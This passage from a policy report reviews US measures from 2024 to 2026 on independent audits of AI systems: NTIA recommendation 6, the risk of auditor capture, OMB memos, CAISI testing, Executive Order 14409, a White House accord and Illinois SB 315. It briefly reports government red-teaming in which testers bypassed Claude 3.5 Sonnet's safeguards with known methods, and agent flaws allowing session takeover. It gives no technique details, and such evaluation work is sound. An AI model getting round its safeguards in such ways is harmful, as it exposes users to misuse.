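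### Critics who thought audits too weak

Other critics feared that audits would demand too little of companies. Three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), published a *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* in August 2023, which Goodman quoted at length. The groups objected to any regime that relies mainly on auditing, especially when companies audit themselves or hire contractors to audit them. In their view, such regimes seem strong but entrench the industry's leaders, overburden small businesses and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law. They wanted companies to prove that their products are not harmful.

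Like Engine and the Chamber, the campaigners worried about small businesses. The business groups wanted fewer obligations, but the campaigners wanted firm rules that don't depend on what an auditor decides. The Cordell Institute, a research centre on technology law and policy, argued similarly that audits and certificates won't create trust unless strong consumer and civil rights protections back them up.

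A related fear was audit-washing, in which a company uses an audit with weak criteria to make a system look safer than it is. Goodman had coined the term in a 2023 article with Julia Trehu. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, told the NTIA that audits avoid this problem only if auditors have enough independence and access, and the right incentives. The Center for Democracy & Technology described how capture can happen when a company avoids rigorous auditors and hires one that does superficial work. This can happen without any auditor lying, because strict auditors get less business.

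New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires audits of AI hiring tools. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. This is evidence against the idea that making audits compulsory is enough, though it is weaker evidence about how a mandate with a wider scope would work.

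Goodman's main safeguards were openness about audit methods, government inspections alongside private audits, and federal staff able to step in when auditors fall short. These could expose a bad audit after the fact, but they leave the company free to choose its auditor, and the capture begins with that choice. The research institute Data & Society had suggested a different way of paying for audits. Goodman cited the idea in a footnote, but recommendation 6 has no rule on who selects or pays the auditor.

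### Who should choose and pay the auditor

By 2026 this gap had become a central point of dispute. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, describes a growing consensus across industry, research, civil society and both political parties that outsiders should test AI models before deployment. But Garcia and Siegel Singh wrote that safety claims still rested entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they had selected. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds that many assessors are small organisations, so they can easily become financially dependent on the developers they evaluate.

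Garcia and Siegel Singh proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, so developers could no longer pick their own. Fees from companies that opt in would pay for the system. An auditor from the clearinghouse could reach the top grade on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of independence.

They did not simply give the job to an existing agency, as the NTIA might have done. They argued that two Supreme Court decisions had weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. If they are right, the federal backstop that Goodman relied on is weaker than it looked in 2024.

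In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), who runs the assessment firm Schellman, criticised a White House accord with AI companies for requesting independent assessments without defining who may carry them out or what independence requires. Desai wanted minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their conflicts of interest and independent review of their work. These measures would be less disruptive than the clearinghouse because developers could still choose which assessors to hire. Schellman sells AI assessments, so it has a commercial interest in accreditation.

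The Center for Democracy and Technology found a wider range of proposals. Some would have private organisations certify models against particular claims or requirements. Others would create a single testing body, have government approve systems before release, or place outside assessors inside AI companies. The Center warned that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than the public. Co-author Miranda Bogen told Broadband Breakfast that outside testing alone won't make the most advanced models safe (*CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

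Of these proposals, neutral assignment addresses capture most directly, but the opt-in fee is a weak point because the developers with the most to fear from a strict auditor have the least reason to join, unless Congress or their customers require it.

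## Checking what was carried out from 2024 to 2026

The NTIA could recommend audits but not order them, so presidents, agencies and legislatures had to carry out recommendation 6. None of the federal measures in the table below requires a private company to submit a high-risk system to an outside evaluator. Illinois has passed such a requirement, but only for large developers of the most advanced models.

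| Measure | Binding? | Systems covered | Evaluator | Before release or use? | Results public? | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget office memo M-24-10 (March 2024) | On federal agencies | Agencies' own AI that affects rights or safety | Agency staff who did not build it | Yes | Lists of uses, not full evaluations | Agency stops using it, unless it has a waiver or extension |
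| Memo M-25-21 (April 2025), which replaced it | On federal agencies | Agencies' own "high-impact" AI | Agency staff who did not build it | Yes | Lists of uses, not full evaluations | Agency stops using it, unless it has a waiver |
| AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) agreements | No | Advanced models from companies that agree | Government | Sometimes | Some reports | Company decides |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Not on developers | Models above a classified threshold for cyber capability | Government | Yes, if the developer agrees | No duty to publish | No power to refuse a licence |
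| White House accord (September 2026) | "Morally" | Signatories' frontier models | Outsider the company hires | Not a condition of release | No duty to publish | Company fixes it, under board oversight |
| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | Yes | Large developers' frontier models | Third party | Annual, not tied to a release | Law sets publication rules | Skipping the audit breaks state law |

### Evaluation inside the Biden administration

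The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-24-10 on 28 March 2024, the day after the NTIA published its report. It covered federal agencies' own use of AI, except in national security systems. Before an agency used a system that affected people's rights or safety, it had to assess the likely impact, test the system in realistic conditions and have it independently evaluated. From 1 December 2024, agencies had to stop using any such system that didn't comply, unless OMB allowed more time or the agency's chief AI officer waived a requirement.

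The memorandum attached a real consequence, which most later measures lack. But "independent" had a weaker meaning in the memorandum than in the NTIA's report. The evaluator could be the chief AI officer, an oversight board or another office of the same agency, provided it had no direct part in developing the system. Its main task was to review the impact assessment and the test results. An agency that deploys a system and then reviews it is doing a self-assessment in the NTIA's sense, even if different staff build and review it. When the agency has bought the system, its review is more independent of the vendor.

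The administration relied on agreements with private developers. In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give it access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later OpenAI's o1, and published the results.

The Sonnet report shows both the value and the limits of this arrangement. Testers got round the model's built-in safeguards in most of their attempts, using publicly known methods. This was useful information from an evaluator that Anthropic didn't pay. But the institute published it in November, about four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and had no power to demand a fix or delay a release. The two governments acted much like the inspectors in recommendation 6, except that they had no right to demand access.

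### What survived the change of president

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The order had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to make developers of very large models report their training plans, security measures and red-teaming results to the government. Companies could do the red-teaming themselves, so the revocation ended a duty to disclose, which belongs to the first link in Goodman's accountability chain, rather than a duty to undergo independent evaluation.

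M-24-10 outlived the order by a few weeks. On 23 January 2025 Trump told the budget office to revise it, and on 3 April the office replaced it with M-25-21. The new memorandum merged the categories of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one, called high-impact AI. These are the evaluation duties it kept and the main one it dropped:

- **Testing before use: kept.** An agency without access to a vendor's code or data can test the system by querying it and studying the outputs.
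- **Impact assessment: kept.** It covers the system's purpose, its data, its costs and its possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.
- **Independent review: kept in a reduced form.** It is now one part of the impact assessment and no longer a separate duty. The reviewer still comes from inside the agency.
- **Monitoring after deployment: kept.**
- **Stopping the use of systems that don't comply: kept,** with waivers. Agencies had a year to put the practices in place.
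- **An express duty to assess effects on fairness and mitigate algorithmic discrimination: dropped.** An agency could still look for discrimination as part of its assessment of civil rights.

Most of the evaluation procedure therefore survived, though the rhetoric of both administrations makes this easy to miss. But neither memorandum applied to banks or employers that used AI for their own purposes, or required an evaluator from outside the agency.

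The institute's testing work also continued after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025. He kept voluntary agreements with developers as its main tool and directed it towards security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which together could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. This case shows that voluntary testing can get results when the company wants to know about a problem and can fix it cheaply, but it is little evidence of what happens when a finding would delay a profitable product.

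The United States federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, included a section on evaluation. It called on NIST and CAISI to publish guidelines for agencies to evaluate AI for their own purposes, and to support research on measuring AI systems. CAISI was to lead tests of frontier models for national security risks in partnership with developers, and to examine models from rival countries. The plan also suggested that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. That suggestion comes closest to recommendation 6, but it would not make evaluations mandatory. The plan mostly assigned work to agencies and did not require any developer to be evaluated.

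CAISI's independence later came into question. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department and appears to be CAISI renamed, since Trump had ordered agencies in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A government tester doesn't depend on a developer's fees, but it can face political pressure to pass a favoured company or fail an unpopular one.

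### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending computer networks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

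Section 3, on evaluation, gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified process and a voluntary framework. The classified process measures how good AI models are at cyber operations and includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose.

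So the government may see a model before almost anyone else outside the company. But the order sets a maximum period and no minimum, and a developer can decline. Trump also specified that section 3 does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order therefore can't support even the limited certification before release that Goodman wanted government to consider. Congress could still create a licence, and an agency could still use powers it holds under another law.

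The scope is also much narrower than the NTIA's, since a biased hiring tool with no cyber capability falls outside it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, criticises the order because the NSA director can both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as third-party assessors. These centres already have defence contracts and secure facilities, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu acknowledges that an extra assessor would take time and resources but considers this manageable.

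This would add a second expert check to the process. It would do less to make the process independent of government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate the centres and already pays many of them.

Outsiders have little chance to judge how any of this works. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that the administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, probably the one that section 3 called for, and that organisations on the left and right had asked for its release. There are good reasons to keep test questions about hacking secret, but the reasons for also keeping the rules for taking part secret are less clear.

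### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the signatories. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four "layers of controls and audits", which apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models:

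- internal controls that monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

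The external assessor's job is to judge whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so this is close to claim validation, and a company with modest controls could pass easily. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also lets a company choose an assessor who applies no published criteria, and the NTIA would not have called that assessor's work an audit.

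The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time, but Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord created no new regulatory requirements. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no one had announced a way to enforce it. Trump called it morally binding and praised the companies' "self-policing". He also told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models, although the accord depends on outsiders doing so. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Duball noted that he left out the FTC, one of the regulators that Davidson had expected to build audits into their work.

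In October the law professor Evelyn Aswad raised "some inconvenient questions" in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, about independent evaluations of frontier AI. Aswad called for more work on an evaluation system that is meaningful, viable, effective and transparent. The accord offers little on transparency, because it has no rule on what an evaluator may tell the public.

Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assessments, objected in Fortune in November that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. A developer might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree a scope so narrow that it missed the main risks. Customers might still take a favourable report as approval of the whole system. Desai also asked what happens when a developer disputes a serious finding or presses the assessor to soften it. Desai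 has a commercial interest, but the objection is valid given the accord's wording.

The closest thing to a defence came on the day of the signing, before Desai's article, when Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. He conceded that the terms were unfinished but didn't address the point about who picks the assessor.

The companies then agreed on dates. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that officials met the six signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI, which it now owns. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to hold a meeting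 of its independent board committee by then to review compliance.

The order of these dates is awkward because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards the auditor will check. That could be an advantage if the auditor helps expose gaps in the draft, but an auditor who helps write the standards would then be reviewing its own work. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, an article for The Next Web, that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the deadlines requires a company to publish the result or specifies what would disqualify an auditor.

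### Anthropic's position

Anthropic has asked more of governments than the accord does. Its June 2026 policy framework proposed that frontier developers be required to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators, disclose results and incidents, and answer to the government (Anthropic, 2026). If an agency or Congress made that binding, it would be much like recommendation 6, but only for catastrophic risks from frontier models.

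Anthropic's conduct is harder to assess. In September, Semafor reported that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, which raised fears in the UK that only the US government would get to review frontier models. Such a refusal would not breach the accord, which lets each company choose its partner. But it shows how much a voluntary system depends on a developer's decision each time, even if that developer supports compulsory evaluation in principle.

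### State laws and federal bills

Illinois SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires audits that were previously left to the developer's choice. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, with audits starting in 2028. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the law also has rules on auditor access, record-keeping and publishing audit results. Developers must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, update it every year, and issue a transparency report before they deploy a new or modified frontier model.

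Of the measures in the table, SB 315 is the closest to a mandatory audit in the NTIA's sense, because it has a binding duty, an outside auditor and material to audit against. The delay until 2028 is also consistent with Goodman's suggestion that audit requirements might need to start late. But the audit is annual, so a developer could release a model and withdraw it before an auditor examined it. The law also covers developers based on the kind of model they build, so a small firm selling a high-risk hiring tool is not covered.

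Other states have started with oversight of the auditors. The Coalition, which campaigns for AI transparency and advised on the California and Illinois measures, lists two California laws that work together. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for these auditors, known as independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state could license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

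These laws address Desai's worry about unqualified auditors under the accord. According to the Coalition, though, neither California nor Virginia requires developers to undergo audits. A register also helps only if the state removes bad auditors from it.

In Congress, three bills that senators introduced in 2025 show the range of federal options:

- The VET AI Act, from John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, would have NIST develop voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators.
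- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers of advanced AI take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy before deployment, with heavy daily fines for those who refuse.
- The AI Civil Rights Act, from Ed Markey, would require independent audits of algorithms that make or shape important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit.

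Markey's bill comes closest to recommendation 6, because it covers systems according to their use and involves an outside party. It is unlikely to pass in the current Congress. In September 2026, Duball described Congress as at an impasse and Trump as still opposed to federal legislation. Any of these bills that hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Whether the measures cite the NTIA report

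Neither Executive Order 14409 nor the accord's four commitments mention the NTIA or its report. The report borrowed from M-24-10, rather than the reverse, since Goodman drew on the budget office's draft for the high-risk categories. The Transparency Coalition names NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, not the NTIA report, as the baseline that state legislators are building on.

The similarities between Illinois's audits and the NTIA's are weak evidence that the NTIA's report influenced the state's legislators. Unions, researchers and AI companies were already proposing outside audits to the NTIA in 2023, and the legislators could have taken the idea from any of them or, like the NTIA, from financial auditing.
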